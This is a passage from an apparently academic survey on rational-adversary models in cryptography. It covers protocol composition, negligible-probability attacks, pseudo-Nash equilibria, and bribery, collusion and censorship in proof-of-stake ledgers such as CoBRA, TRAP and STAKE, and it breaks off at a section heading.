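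Optimality depends much more on the zero-sum assumption, because an optimal protocol may still leave the attacker with a profitable attack. Suppose that a privacy breach is worth 6 to the attacker and each corruption costs 1. In one protocol, the best attack corrupts five parties and always succeeds, which earns 6 − 5 = 1. In another, the best attack corrupts one party and succeeds 40% of the time, which earns 2.4 − 1 = 1.4. The first protocol ranks higher under the zero-sum assumption, because the attacker's expenses count as a benefit to the designer. People whose data are at stake would probably prefer the second.

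The ranking also weighs breaches by their value to the attacker rather than the harm they cause. A thief may value medical records more than the chance to falsify a test result, even though the false result could harm the patient far more. A designer who minimises the thief's profit would protect the records first.

Badertscher and colleagues drop the zero-sum assumption to analyse Bitcoin, where the designer also wants honest participants to earn as much as possible. They give the designer a separate utility function and evaluate it with the same simulators and environments that determine the attacker's score. If more than one simulator or environment qualifies, they use the simulator that is best for the designer and the environment that is worst. This makes the model more realistic, but security no longer implies that the designer has a reason to keep the protocol, so they have to prove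 that separately. They also have to choose two suitable utility functions instead of one. Badertscher, Lu and Zikas later found, in *A Rational Protocol Treatment of 51% Attacks*, that the attacker's function in the Bitcoin analysis gave the attacker no incentive for a kind of attack that had happened in practice.

Another option is to estimate only the designer's losses. *Adversarial procurement in blockchains* (Bahrani, Neuder and Weinberg, 2026) studies protocols that pay untrusted participants for work that is expensive to do but easy to check. The designer minimises its worst-case loss over everything an attacker might do. To do this, the designer must estimate how much it would lose from a failure, which it is in a better position to know than how much an unidentified attacker would gain.

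## Combining protocols, and attacks that almost never succeed

Cryptographers build large protocols out of smaller ones. An auction might use one protocol to broadcast messages, another to seal the bids and a third to compute the winner. Designers would like to analyse each part separately, then rely on it wherever they use it. Classical security allows this, but security against a rational attacker often doesn't, because an attack that is unattractive against one part may be worthwhile in the larger system. A large enough prize can also make an attack worth attempting even if it has almost no chance of success.

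### Replacing an ideal component

A designer usually first proves a larger protocol secure assuming that the parties have an ideal component, such as a perfect broadcast channel, and then replaces each use of the channel with a real protocol, such as Dolev and Strong's. In Canetti's framework, a protocol that is secure on its own remains secure in any context, because its security proof has to cover every environment, including one that runs the rest of the larger protocol. If the replacement made a noticeable difference to the larger protocol, this environment could tell the real component from the ideal one, which the component's security rules out.

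A proof that a protocol is secure against rational attackers covers only attackers with certain payoffs for that protocol's outcomes. When the protocol is part of a larger one, the attacker cares about the final result, and may accept a bad outcome in one part to get a better result overall.

### Two lies that pay only together

Groce and colleagues found that the classical construction of consensus from broadcast, in which every party broadcasts its input and takes the majority, fails because of this problem. Their counterexample is in the full version of their paper. The one below is not theirs, but is small enough to check by hand.

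Alice and Bob are honest, and the attacker controls Carol. The attacker most prefers agreement on 1 and least prefers disagreement, with *u*₁ = 2, *u*₀ = 1 and *u*₂ = 0. The three use a broadcast protocol that suits alarms, where 1 means "alarm":

1. The sender sends its bit to the two receivers.
2. Each receiver tells the other which bit it received.
3. A receiver outputs 1 if either message was a 1, and 0 otherwise. The sender outputs its own bit.

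On its own, this protocol is secure against the attacker. If Carol is the sender, she gets the attacker's favourite outcome by sending 1 to both receivers. If Alice sends 1, Bob outputs 1 whatever Carol tells him. If Alice sends 0, Carol can claim to have received a 1, but then Bob outputs 1 while Alice outputs 0. This disagreement has a payoff of 0, whereas honesty has a payoff of 1.

Now suppose all three broadcast their inputs this way and take the majority. Alice and Bob both have input 0, and Carol broadcasts 1. The table lists the values Alice and Bob end up with for the broadcasts by Alice, Bob and Carol, in that order.

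| Carol's false reports | Alice's values | Bob's values | Outputs | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | both 0 | 1 |
| tells Bob that Alice sent 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | Alice 0, Bob 1 | 0 |
| also tells Alice that Bob sent 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | both 1 | 2 |

The attacker's best response is to tell both lies, which makes Alice and Bob agree on a value that neither started with. The attacker loses 1 by telling one lie but gains 1 by telling both. The designer can't repair the analysis by choosing a better payoff for disagreement in Alice's broadcast, because the value of that disagreement to the attacker depends on what Carol does in Bob's broadcast.

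If the parties sent their bits to each other without the second step, the majority rule would be secure, because Carol could not interfere with what Alice and Bob told each other. This simpler broadcast is also secure against this attacker on its own. Two components can therefore have the same rational guarantee even though only one is safe to use in a given protocol.

The construction of broadcast from consensus avoids this problem. The output of the consensus is also the output of the broadcast, so the attacker has the same payoffs in both.

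### Composition in the attack game

Garay and colleagues prove a composition theorem for their game between a designer and an attacker. Suppose a protocol Π uses an ideal component *H*, and a real protocol Ψ is classically secure for *H*'s task. Then replacing *H* with Ψ doesn't noticeably increase the payoff of the best attack on Π.

This holds because an attack's score depends only on which simulators can reproduce it. For every attack on the version with Ψ, classical security provides an attack on the version with *H* that looks the same to every environment. Any simulator that reproduces one also reproduces the other, so both attacks have the same score.

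If Ψ is only attack-payoff secure, Garay and colleagues prove just an upper bound on how much the designer can lose by using it. The safest approach is therefore to build the components to classical standards and use the attacker's preferences only when analysing the complete protocol. This reduces the savings from rational security. For example, Yamashita and Yasunaga's five-round broadcast may not be safe inside a larger protocol, even if the attacker there is also timid.

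Garay and colleagues say that earlier rational models did not even support replacing an ideal component with a classically secure one. Their argument resembles Kol and Naor's objection to breakable encryption in rational secret sharing. A real component has a tiny chance of failing, and self-interested participants may have a reason to gamble on that failure.

### A gamble on one guess

A commitment scheme lets a sender commit to a message without revealing it, like putting it in a sealed envelope. The sender can later reveal the message but can't change it. Psomas and colleagues note that no scheme can both hide the message perfectly and bind the sender perfectly. If the binding is perfect, anyone with enough time can find the message by trying every possibility.

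Suppose one guess breaks a commitment with probability 2^(−128) and the prize is 2^130. The guess has an expected value of 2^130 · 2^(−128) = 4, so a player who maximises expected utility should try it if it costs less than 4. Yet a player who had made a billion guesses a second since the beginning of the universe, each at a fresh commitment, would have had about a one in 800 billion chance of winning even once.

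The problem remains when players are limited to feasible computation, because a player who can't try all 2^128 possibilities can still try a million. If guessing has no downside, trying two million would be better, and the same holds for any feasible number of guesses, so no feasible strategy is a best response.

A common solution is to ignore negligible gains. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* illustrates this with a game in which player 1 picks a string *x* and sends *f*(*x*), where *f* is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Player 2 then tries to name *x*, and gets 1 for succeeding and −1 for failing. Player 2 always wins if given unlimited computing power. If both players are limited to feasible computation, it is a computational Nash equilibrium for both to choose at random, because neither can raise their expected payoff by more than a negligible amount by switching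 to another feasible strategy.

This works because the prize is fixed. Psomas and colleagues describe a game whose prize grows with κ, the number of bits player 1 commits to. Player 2 guesses the bits and receives 2^ℓ for getting ℓ right. A random guess earns (3/2)^κ on average. An attack that breaks the commitment with probability μ adds about 2^κ · μ. The scheme's security guarantees only that μ is negligible, so μ could be 2^(−κ/2), which would make the gain about 2^(κ/2), and this grows with κ.

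Nobody can offer a prize of 2^130 dollars. If the prize is a billion dollars, or about 2^30, a guess that succeeds with probability 2^(−128) is worth 2^(−98) dollars, which is less than the cost of the electricity used to make it. A designer who knows an upper limit on the prize can also use longer keys. Tiny gains are mainly a problem for proofs that require an exact Nash equilibrium or use backward induction.

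### Charging for computation, or limiting the chance of success

*Game Theory with Costly Computation* (Halpern and Pass, 2010) lets a player's utility depend on how much computation their strategy needs. In one example, a player sees a large odd number and can say whether it is prime. A right answer earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. In ordinary game theory, the best strategy is to work out the answer however long the number is. Halpern and Pass expect most people to take the dollar once the number is large enough, because the extra dollar for a right answer isn't worth the computation.

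The same approach can justify ignoring small gains. A player has no reason to switch strategies for a gain of ε if the effort or expense of switching outweighs it. This is plausible for cryptographic protocols, because participants can often download the honest program for free, while a cheater has to write a new one.

Halpern and Pass also define secure protocols in terms of games. They consider games in which it is an equilibrium for players to give their true inputs to a trusted mediator and follow its recommendation. A protocol is secure if running it in place of the mediator is also an equilibrium in every such game. They prove that this definition is equivalent to a variant of the classical one, essentially provided that players never prefer to do more computation.

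However, a game with computation costs may have no equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose randomising costs 2 and a fixed choice costs 1. Each player does better with the fixed choice that beats the opponent's most likely move than by randomising, but no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. The designer must also estimate the costs, and a cost below 4 would not deter an attacker from making the guess when the prize is 2^130.

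*Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* limits the probability of success instead. For each security parameter *k* and error level ε, it allows only strategies that run in feasible time and break the cryptography with probability at most ε. The paper uses this method to study players who respond to each other's messages. It can't require them to play optimally after every message, because for any message there is a short program that already contains the right answer. It requires only that no player relies on an empty threat, meaning a threat to respond in a way the player would not choose when the time came.

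### Comparing sample means

Psomas and colleagues keep the original payoffs and change how players compare strategies. Suppose that a player observes *m* independent runs in which they follow their strategy and *m* in which they deviate, and compares the average payoffs. If *Ū* is the average from following the strategy and *Ū*′ the average from deviating, a set of strategies is an (*m*, ε)-pseudo-Nash equilibrium if

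Pr[*Ū*′ ≥ *Ū*] − Pr[*Ū* ≥ *Ū*′] ≤ ε

for every player and every deviation. Ties count in both probabilities and cancel out.

For the guess with a prize of 2^130 and *m* = 2^21 (about two million runs), the chance that at least one guess succeeds is at most 2^(−107). If none succeeds, the player sees no gain from guessing, so the difference is at most 2^(−107), however large the prize is.

The full definition ties the number of runs to the security parameter κ. For every power *c*, there must be a larger power *d* such that, with *m* = κ^*d* runs, the difference is below 1/κ^*c* for all sufficiently large κ. If the game doesn't change with κ and its payoffs are bounded, this is equivalent to an ordinary Nash equilibrium, because the sample averages approach the expected payoffs as *m* grows.

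The main result is a replacement theorem. If a set of strategies is a pseudo-Nash equilibrium in a game with an ideal component, it remains one when a protocol that is secure against a single corrupted party replaces the component. To prove this, Psomas and colleagues suppose that a player could visibly gain by deviating in the real game. The simulator turns this deviation into an ideal-game deviation with computationally indistinguishable payoffs. Such payoffs give the same result in the comparison of averages, so the player would visibly gain in the ideal game too. This contradicts the assumption that the strategies are a pseudo-Nash equilibrium there.

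The theorem lets a game theorist treat a commitment as ideal, without analyzing the cryptography that implements it. It doesn't cover coalitions, and it requires the component to be classically secure, so it would not apply to the consensus protocol that Carol attacked.

### An auction with a shuffled list of bids

In a second-price auction, the item goes to whoever bids most, but the price is the runner-up's bid. Bidding one's true value is at least as good as any other bid, whatever the others do. In an example by Psomas and colleagues, bidders can also earn a large reward *R* by identifying the person who values the item most, which might help them in later auctions. Each bidder submits a commitment to their bid, and the auctioneer publishes the commitments in shuffled order. To prove the price, the auctioneer opens only the commitment to the second-highest bid.

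If the shuffle is perfectly random, the position of the opened commitment doesn't reveal who submitted it. A real auctioneer might generate the shuffle from a short key, which somebody could guess.

Suppose Alice values the item at 100, Bob at 90 and everyone else at less. If Bob bids 90, the opened commitment is his, so he learns nothing by undoing the shuffle. If he bids 1,000, he wins, pays 100 and loses 10, but the opened commitment is now Alice's, and he can identify her by undoing the shuffle. When a guess at the key succeeds with probability 2^(−128), bidding 1,000 and guessing the key is profitable if *R* is greater than about 10 · 2^128. Truthful bidding is then no longer a Nash equilibrium.

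Psomas and colleagues say that undoing the shuffle doesn't help truthful bidders. This claim is slightly too strong, since the third-highest bidder could undo the shuffle to rule out Bob, but their conclusion about overbidding still holds.

The example shows that a negligible chance of success can affect the bidding itself, because Bob changes his bid instead of bidding truthfully and also trying a key. Under pseudo-Nash equilibrium, truthful bidding remains an equilibrium, as in the ideal auction, because it gives Bob 0, while the other plan loses 10 in practically every run he could observe.

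### Assumptions about the world and about behaviour

The replacement theorem is meant for components whose security depends on what Psomas and colleagues call state-of-the-world assumptions, such as that a problem is hard or a piece of hardware is secure. These assumptions don't depend on what the players want. If reversing a function is infeasible, it is infeasible for every player in every game, so the analyst can replace the component with an ideal one before considering anyone's incentives.

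A component that needs an honest majority works only if most participants choose to follow the protocol. The game is supposed to predict those choices, so an analyst who replaces the component with an ideal one has already assumed part of the answer.

Psomas and colleagues illustrate this with a blockchain that records when miners, the participants who maintain it, complete a task. Suppose finishing quickly earns 10 but costs 12, while finishing slowly earns 3 and costs nothing. With an ideal ledger, a miner does best to work slowly and earn 3. But on some blockchains miners can manipulate the timestamps, so a miner could work slowly, record an early time and collect 10. The prediction based on an ideal ledger fails because the miners also run the ledger that times their work.

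The theorem's formal condition draws this line less sharply. A five-party protocol that needs an honest majority is secure against a single corrupted party, because the other four are honest. The theorem therefore applies, and no party gains noticeably by deviating alone. But if three of the five have a reason to deviate together, the protocol's security no longer holds.

### Rare events with enormous stakes

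Ignoring rare events can reverse the ranking of two strategies. Psomas and colleagues compare a strategy that pays 0 or 2 with equal probability, averaging 1, with a strategy that pays 2^(2κ) with probability 2^(−κ) and otherwise nothing, averaging 2^κ. Under their definition, the first is at least as good, because a player who observes a feasible number of runs will almost never see the second pay. At κ = 10, however, the second pays about a million once in every 1,024 runs on average, and many people would prefer it. The definition applies only when κ is large enough, and doesn't specify how large.

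The same gap appears in their treatment of Halpern and Teague's secret-sharing protocol. They stop the protocol after about κ attempts, each of which reveals the secret with probability 1/27. The protocol then has a known last round, which Halpern and Teague's theorem rules out. It is still a pseudo-Nash equilibrium because the chance of reaching that round, about (26/27)^κ, is negligible. At κ = 128, though, this chance is about 0.8%, which participants could notice after a few hundred runs. Reducing it to 2^(−40) requires κ to be at least 735.

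A system with 128-bit keys has only one value of κ. If an analyst treats the guess with a prize of 2^130 as a single fixed game, pseudo-Nash equilibrium is equivalent to Nash equilibrium, so the expected gain of 4 counts. Under the full definition, the analyst can disregard the gain only by treating the game as one of a family in which the chance of success shrinks as the keys get longer.

The comparison also leaves out rare losses. A player would accept a 2^(−κ) chance of losing 2^(2κ) in return for one extra cent, because the player gets the cent in almost every run. This may predict fairly well how people behave, and Psomas and colleagues suggest a connection with prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge risks. But the comparison is a poor way to decide which risks a hospital or a bank should take.

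Classical security has a similar limitation, since it bounds the probability of a failure, not the expected damage. In Garay and colleagues' attack game, a breach with negligible probability doesn't affect the score, however much it is worth, because a simulator can leave it out undetected. If the possible damage has a known limit, a designer can compensate by choosing longer keys. When the best attack is guessing, each extra bit halves the expected damage, so damage of 2^130 requires only about 130 more bits than damage of 1.

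## Rational and malicious parties together: collusion, bribes and stakes

A large system will probably face more than one kind of attacker. Some participants want to make money, a few may want to do damage whatever they lose by it, and some machines malfunction. Most of the models so far treat these groups separately, although one message-transmission protocol tolerates a malicious attacker among rational ones. Separate treatment misses the possibility that someone who wants to do damage will pay someone who wants to make money.

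In 2005, Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues introduced the BAR model, in which participants are Byzantine, altruistic (called honest in other models) or rational. Avarikioti, Kokoris Kogias and colleagues (2025) point out in *CoBRA* that the BAR model and many later papers assume that rational participants act independently. This assumption rules out both cartels and bribes.

### Resilience and immunity

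Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, allow for collusion and malice. They define two properties of a set of strategies σ:

- *k*-resilience: no coalition of up to *k* players has a joint deviation that makes any of its members better off. In symbols, *u*ᵢ(σ) ≥ *u*ᵢ(τ_C, σ₋_C) for every such coalition *C*, every joint deviation τ_C and every member *i* of *C*.
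- *t*-immunity: whatever any *t* players do, nobody else ends up worse off. In symbols, *u*ᵢ(τ_T, σ₋_T) ≥ *u*ᵢ(σ) for every set *T* of up to *t* players, every joint strategy τ_T and every player *i* outside *T*.

Resilience concerns the payoffs of the players who deviate, and immunity concerns everyone else's. Neither implies the other. Suppose five people each store a copy of a shared archive, and one copy is enough for all of them. If any four delete their copies, the fifth loses nothing, so the arrangement is 4-immune. But each person saves disk space by deleting, so the arrangement isn't a Nash equilibrium, which is the same as 1-resilience. Conversely, Abraham and colleagues give a protocol for a secret that takes all *n* shares to recover. It is resilient to coalitions of *n* − 1, but a single malicious participant can withhold a share and leave everyone without the secret.

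Their version of resilience is stricter than most because it rules out deviations even if they help only one member of the coalition. Such deviations can still occur, because that member may have hijacked the others' machines or may gain enough to compensate them.

A (*k*, *t*)-robust equilibrium is *t*-immune, and a coalition of up to *k* rational players gains nothing by deviating from it, whatever strategy the *t* malicious players use. The inequality Abraham and colleagues give covers only the coalition's payoffs. They say it reduces to immunity when *k* = 0, but with an empty coalition it requires nothing, so immunity has to be a separate condition.

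For secret sharing, they sketch how to reach such an equilibrium without knowing the players' exact utilities. The number *m* of shares needed to recover the secret must satisfy *k* + *t* < *m* ≤ *n* − 2*k* − 2*t*. With ten participants, two colluding and one malicious, *m* must be 4.

Robustness has to hold for every strategy of the malicious players, and one such strategy is to pay 100 to anybody who deviates. Following the protocol is then a best response only if it is worth at least 100 more than deviating without the bribe. No protocol can meet this condition for bribes of every size, so a designer has to assume a limit on the attacker's funds or accept a weaker guarantee. *CoBRA* does both. It assumes that malicious participants start with no spare money, and it tolerates bribes that merely delay a transaction. It requires only that, for each strategy that contributes to lasting harm,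 a rational participant has a harmless alternative that is never worse and sometimes better.

### How one bribe breaks a ledger

Proof-of-stake ledgers show how combining rational and malicious parties causes problems. The participants who run such a ledger are called validators, and each locks up a deposit of *D* coins, its stake. They vote on blocks of transactions by signing them. A block becomes final when it has a quorum certificate, a set of signatures from a fixed number *q* of validators. To tolerate *f* malicious validators, a ledger usually has *n* = 3*f* + 1 validators and a quorum of *q* = 2*f* + 1. For *f* = 33, this gives 100 validators and a quorum of 67.

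Any two groups of 67 validators out of 100 have at least 34 members in common. If at most 33 validators are malicious, at least one of those shared members is honest and won't sign two conflicting blocks. Conflicting blocks therefore can't both get certificates.

The ledger is safe against 33 malicious validators or one rational validator, but not against both together. Suppose one of the 67 honest validators is rational instead. Alone, it can't produce a second certificate and has no reason to try, but the 33 malicious validators can pay it to join them. The 34 conspirators divide the 66 honest validators into two groups of 33, delay the messages between the groups, and show each group a different block. They sign both blocks, so each block gets 33 + 34 = 67 signatures. The conspirators can then double-spend by paying a seller on one branch of the ledger and spending the same coins again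 on the other.

The briber and the validators don't have to trust each other. *CoBRA* describes a smart contract that pays validators if the balance of a chosen victim's wallet stays the same, so they get the money only if they keep the victim's transactions off the blockchain.

### What a deposit can deter

Conflicting certificates are also evidence against the validators who signed them. At least 34 validators must have signed both blocks, and anyone can check the signatures. Many ledgers respond by confiscating these validators' deposits, which is called slashing.

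To see when this deters an attack, suppose that the conspirators double-spend *G* coins in total and need *r* rational accomplices. In the worst case, the malicious validators keep nothing for themselves and add *B* coins of their own. Each accomplice then receives (*G* + *B*)/*r* and loses *D*, so joining doesn't pay if

(*G* + *B*)/*r* ≤ *D*.

A sole accomplice who forfeits a deposit of 100 coins to take part in a double-spend of 80 coins loses 20 coins. If the malicious validators add a bribe of 30 coins, the accomplice gains 10.

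The ledger fixes *D* in advance, but *G* can grow. If the conspirators double-spend 80 coins twice before anyone notices, they take 160, and the accomplice still loses only one deposit of 100. *CoBRA* describes an attack in which rational validators spend all their coins on both branches, earn new coins as rewards for running the ledger, and spend those twice as well. If the honest groups stay cut off from each other for long enough, the total exceeds any deposit. The conspirators may also withdraw their deposits before the two groups discover the conflict.

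### Paying conspirators to betray

A designer can try to break up the conspiracy instead of relying on larger deposits. *TRAP* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2021) uses a "baiting" strategy that rewards rational players for exposing an attack. An accomplice can pretend to join, collect the other conspirators' conflicting signatures and hand them in. If each accomplice would earn 80 by joining the attack and 90 by betraying it, rational accomplices will betray it, leaving too few to carry it out.

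If malicious players saw the betrayal coming, they could try to suppress the evidence or claim the reward themselves. Protocols of this kind therefore make everyone submit encrypted messages before anyone reveals their contents, so that a betrayer looks like everyone else until it is too late for the malicious players to react.

*TRAP* reaches agreement among *n* players, of whom *k* are rational and *t* are malicious, if

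*n* > max(3*k*/2 + 3*t*, 2(*k* + *t*)).

The protocol is an equilibrium in which no coalition of the *k* rational players can gain by deviating, whatever the *t* malicious players do. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli also prove that no protocol without a baiting strategy solves this problem. The table gives the limits for 100 players.

| Malicious players | Rational players, at most | Honest players, at least |
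|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 51 |
| 10 | 39 | 51 |
| 20 | 26 | 54 |
| 30 | 6 | 64 |
| 33 | 0 | 67 |

A classical protocol would have to count the 26 rational players in the third row as malicious, bringing the total to 46, above its limit of 33. Baiting doesn't help when 33 players are already malicious.

The analysis also covers only a single decision, and it assumes an upper limit on what the attackers can double-spend. A ledger requires a series of decisions, so the gains can add up. Players learn from earlier rounds and can adapt their strategies, so an equilibrium of the one-off game may not be an equilibrium of the repeated one.

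### Two limits for clients who only listen

*CoBRA* proves two impossibility results for ledgers that use quorum certificates. Both assume that the ledger's clients, such as a shop waiting for a payment, are silent, meaning that they decide based on the certificate they receive without consulting anyone else.

One result is that in a partially synchronous network, where message delays are bounded only after some unknown time, no ledger with the usual quorum is secure once rational and malicious validators together make up a third of the total. The example with one bribe already reaches this limit, since 34 of the 100 validators are not honest. Waiting for news of a conflict doesn't help clients, because they never know whether they have waited long enough. For the same reason, no withdrawal period is certain to outlast the attack.

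If fewer than 33 validators are malicious, a larger quorum can help. With 10 malicious validators and a quorum of 90, any two quorums share at least 80 members, so the ledger can tolerate up to 69 rational validators without conflicting certificates. But if the malicious validators stay silent, the ledger needs every rational validator to vote, and an attacker can halt it by bribing one rational validator to abstain.

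The other result applies even when everyone knows the longest possible message delay. Once rational and malicious validators can fill a quorum on their own, they can issue any number of certificates that no honest validator has seen. They can then spend the same coins with every client by giving each a different certificate. The number of clients is unlimited, so the gain can exceed any deposit. With 100 validators, the attack requires 67 conspirators. The theorem as printed sets a lower threshold, at which conspirators equal honest validators in number. That threshold would rule out CoBRA's own protocol, and the proof relies on the conspirators having a full quorum.

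### Capping the value at risk

CoBRA's protocol works between these two limits. It tolerates 33 malicious and 33 rational validators out of 100 if messages arrive within a known time Δ\*. Honest validators pass on every certificate they see, so they soon learn of any conflict. They finalise a block in full once it is at least Δ\* old and they know of no conflict. They finalise transactions worth at most *D* coins in total from more recent blocks.

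The cap limits *G*. In the largest attack, the 66 conspirators put each of the 34 honest validators on a separate branch, so that every branch has 67 signatures. One branch would have existed anyway, and the other 33 allow the conspirators to double-spend up to 33*D*. The 33 rational accomplices then get *D* each, which equals what each loses. The attack with a single accomplice has only one extra branch, but the accomplice keeps all the proceeds, again *D*.

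In the worst case, rational validators are therefore indifferent between cheating and following the protocol, and the proof assumes that they cheat only for a strict gain. The proof also requires *B* = 0, which is why CoBRA assumes that malicious validators have no spare coins. A designer who doubts either assumption could set the cap below *D*. With a cap of 0.9*D*, for example, the single accomplice would need a further bribe of more than 0.1*D*.

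A cap on payments would slow a busy ledger, so CoBRA relaxes it when more validators sign. With 78 signatures the cap rises to 1.5*D*, and with 85 it disappears. At least 19 of those 85 signatures must come from the 34 honest validators. That is more than half of the honest validators, so no conflicting branch can also gather 85.

*CoBRA* tests how often this would happen on one million consecutive blocks of Cosmos, a proof-of-stake network. More than 99% of the blocks exceeded the required participation of five-sixths. The longest stretch below it lasted 147 blocks, or about 15 minutes. At the median daily volume of $17 million, roughly $180,000 changes hands in that time, which is less than the smallest deposit of an active validator, about $470,000. For Ethereum, the paper cites statistics from the website Beaconscan in which average daily participation stayed above 99%. These figures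 suggest that the cap would rarely delay payments in normal operation, but they don't measure how rational validators respond to bribes.

If more than 33 validators are malicious, deposits can't prevent conflicts, but CoBRA can still compensate the victims as long as fewer than two-thirds are malicious. The cap limits the losses to 33*D*, and the conflicting signatures identify at least 34 validators, whose deposits cover that amount.

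### Deposits compared with liquid funds

*STAKE* (Naderi and Gramoli, 2026) also tolerates 33 malicious and 33 rational validators out of 100, but assumes only partial synchrony. CoBRA's result for such networks does not rule this out, because CoBRA lets the attacker split the network at will, whereas *STAKE* assumes that an attempt to cut a connection between parts of the network succeeds only with a small probability *p*. *STAKE* also requires each validator's deposit *s* to be large enough relative to ℓ, the liquid funds the validator could double-spend.

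Their protocol extends TRAP's baiting to a sequence of decisions. Splitting the network in two takes two successful cuts, so a double-spend succeeds with probability *p*². Suppose that *f* malicious and *k* rational validators plan an attack. If the rational validators all join, each expects to gain *p*²ℓ and loses its deposit *s*, because the protocol eventually identifies all attackers. If they all betray the attack, they recover their own deposits and share those of the malicious validators, which gives each of them *fs*/*k*. Leaving aside attacks that split the network into three or more parts, betrayal is better if

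*fs*/*k* > *p*²ℓ − *s*, or equivalently *s*/ℓ > *p*² · *k*/(*f* + *k*).

If the malicious validators pay out their share of the proceeds as bribes, the gain from joining rises by a factor of (*f* + *k*)/*k*, and the condition becomes *s*/ℓ > *p*².

When *p* = 0.001 and there are as many malicious as rational validators, a deposit of $500 is enough for liquid funds of $1 billion without bribery, and $1,000 with it. If that estimate of *p* is wrong and the true value is 0.01, the required deposits are a hundred times larger. The *p*² in the formula also applies only if the attackers get one attempt at each cut. With ten independent attempts and *p* = 0.01, the chance that at least two succeed is about 0.43% instead of 0.01%, so the deposit would have to be about 43 times larger again.

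Naderi and Gramoli prove that with 33 malicious and 33 rational attackers, 17 of the rational ones must betray the attack to guarantee that every honest validator hears about it in time. They calculate the reward for betrayal assuming that 17 attackers betray, and don't establish what a lone betrayer would earn if the other 32 rational attackers stayed loyal.

### A ledger without honest validators

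*Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty* (Avarikioti, Sofikitis and Stefo, 2026) assumes no honest validators in its model of state machine replication (SMR), which keeps identical copies of a ledger on many machines. Of 100 validators, 33 are malicious and 67 are rational, so the conspirators can always fill a quorum. CoBRA's second impossibility result doesn't apply because the clients are no longer silent.

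The clients rely on full nodes, which store certificates and pass them on but have no deposits or votes. At least one full node must be honest and always online, though nobody needs to know which one. A client that receives a certificate sends it to all the full nodes and waits 2Δ, where Δ is the longest message delay. The certificate reaches the honest node within Δ, and the node forwards it to every online client within another Δ. Clients that were offline ask for past certificates when they return, and wait just as long before they accept anything.

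If one client accepts a payment, any client about to accept a conflicting one at the same time or later has already received the first client's certificates. The second client sees the conflict and freezes, accepting neither branch. Two honest clients therefore never accept conflicting ledgers, whatever the validators do. Clients also check every transaction themselves, since a quorum without honest members might approve the theft of coins.

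The results described here make different assumptions, which is why they don't contradict one another.

| Result | Malicious + rational validators, out of 100 | Message delays | What makes it possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical quorum | 33 + 0 | bounded eventually | 67 honest validators |
| *TRAP* | 20 + 26, for example | bounded eventually | a single decision and a limited prize |
| *CoBRA* | 33 + 33 | known bound | a cap on recent payments, and attackers without spare funds |
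| Naderi and Gramoli | 33 + 33 | bounded eventually | deposits in proportion to liquid funds, and cuts that rarely succeed |
| Avarikioti, Sofikitis and Stefo | 33 + 67 | known bound | clients that communicate and wait, and one honest full node |

Freezing protects the clients' money but stops the ledger, and Avarikioti, Sofikitis and Stefo provide no way to restart it. To cause a freeze, an attacker needs 34 validators to sign two conflicting blocks. It controls 33 and must bribe at least one more, who will demand its deposit minus at most one block's reward. The attacker also loses the deposits of its own validators that sign both blocks. Deposits can therefore make a shutdown expensive, but an attacker who is rich and determined enough can still cause one.

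Deposits also deter validators only while they remain locked. Once former validators have withdrawn their deposits, they have nothing to lose by signing a false history, and a rational one will do so for any positive payment. A client that has been offline since before the withdrawal can't tell the false history from the real one. An honest full node doesn't help, because the client can't distinguish it from a dishonest one. When the set of validators changes over time, the ledger can therefore be guaranteed to keep working only for clients that return before the old deposits are released.

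### How much an attacker can censor

Even if producing conflicting blocks is too expensive, an attacker can bribe validators to leave out particular transactions. This model divides each block's transaction fees equally among the validators who sign its certificate. If only the block's proposer were paid, an attacker could bribe the other signers very cheaply to withhold their signatures.

Let *V* be the total fees of all waiting transactions and *c* the fees of those the attacker wants to exclude. Let ρ be the fraction of the signatures that come from malicious validators. Leaving out the transactions costs each signer *c*/*q*. The (1 − ρ)*q* rational signers therefore demand more than (1 − ρ)*c* in total. The malicious signers earn ρ(*V* − *c*) from the smaller block, and the attacker may add *B* from its own savings. Censorship is possible only if

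(1 − ρ)*c* < ρ(*V* − *c*) + *B*, which simplifies to *c* < ρ*V* + *B*.

With a quorum of 67 that includes all 33 malicious validators, ρ = 33/67, or about 49%. Suppose the waiting transactions carry 670 coins in fees, so a full block pays each signer 10 coins. The attacker can then exclude transactions carrying just under 330 coins in total fees without using its savings.

| Fees excluded | Bribes to 34 rational signers | Fees earned by 33 malicious signers | Needed from savings |
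|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 152 | 182 | 0 |
| 330 | 167.5 | 167.5 | a tiny amount |
| 400 | 203 | 133 | 70 |

The attacker can repeat the first row in every block, because each block's income covers its bribes. In CoBRA, such bribes eventually run out. Its ledger pays rewards only for periods in which at least 67 different validators had blocks accepted, and the malicious and rational validators number only 66, so they would stop their own income by shutting out all the honest validators.

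Without honest validators, users can protect a transaction only by paying more. A transaction is certain to get into the next block if the attacker doesn't use its savings and the transaction's fee is at least ρ/(1 − ρ) = 33/34 of all the other waiting fees combined. In the example, a user would have to offer 330 coins when everybody else together offers 340, which few users could do for an ordinary payment.

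Censorship below the limit reduces the attacker's income, although Avarikioti, Sofikitis and Stefo describe it as free for the attacker. The malicious validators would earn 330 coins per block by signing full blocks, but they keep only 182 − 152 = 30 when they exclude transactions with 300 coins in fees. The loss always equals the excluded fees, so a profit-seeking attacker needs some other benefit from censorship. A malicious attacker can block a single payment with a fee of 1 coin for as long as it wants, losing about 1 coin of income per block.

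## When the assumption of a rational attacker can be trusted

Deposits and fines can make an attack unprofitable, but they stop only attackers who care about profit. When a protocol permits harmful attacks and relies on them not paying, the argument for its safety has five premises:

1. The outcomes in the utility function cover everything the attacker wants.
2. The designer can set limits on what those outcomes are worth.
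3. The attacker finds its best response and plays it.
4. Nothing outside the model pays the attacker.
5. If the protocol relies on detection, being caught costs the attacker something.

A proof of security against malicious adversaries does not depend on any of these premises. Bitcoin is a good test of them because its classical security proofs assume that honest miners hold most of the computing power, while miners are in business to make money.

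### Mining rewards in place of an honest majority

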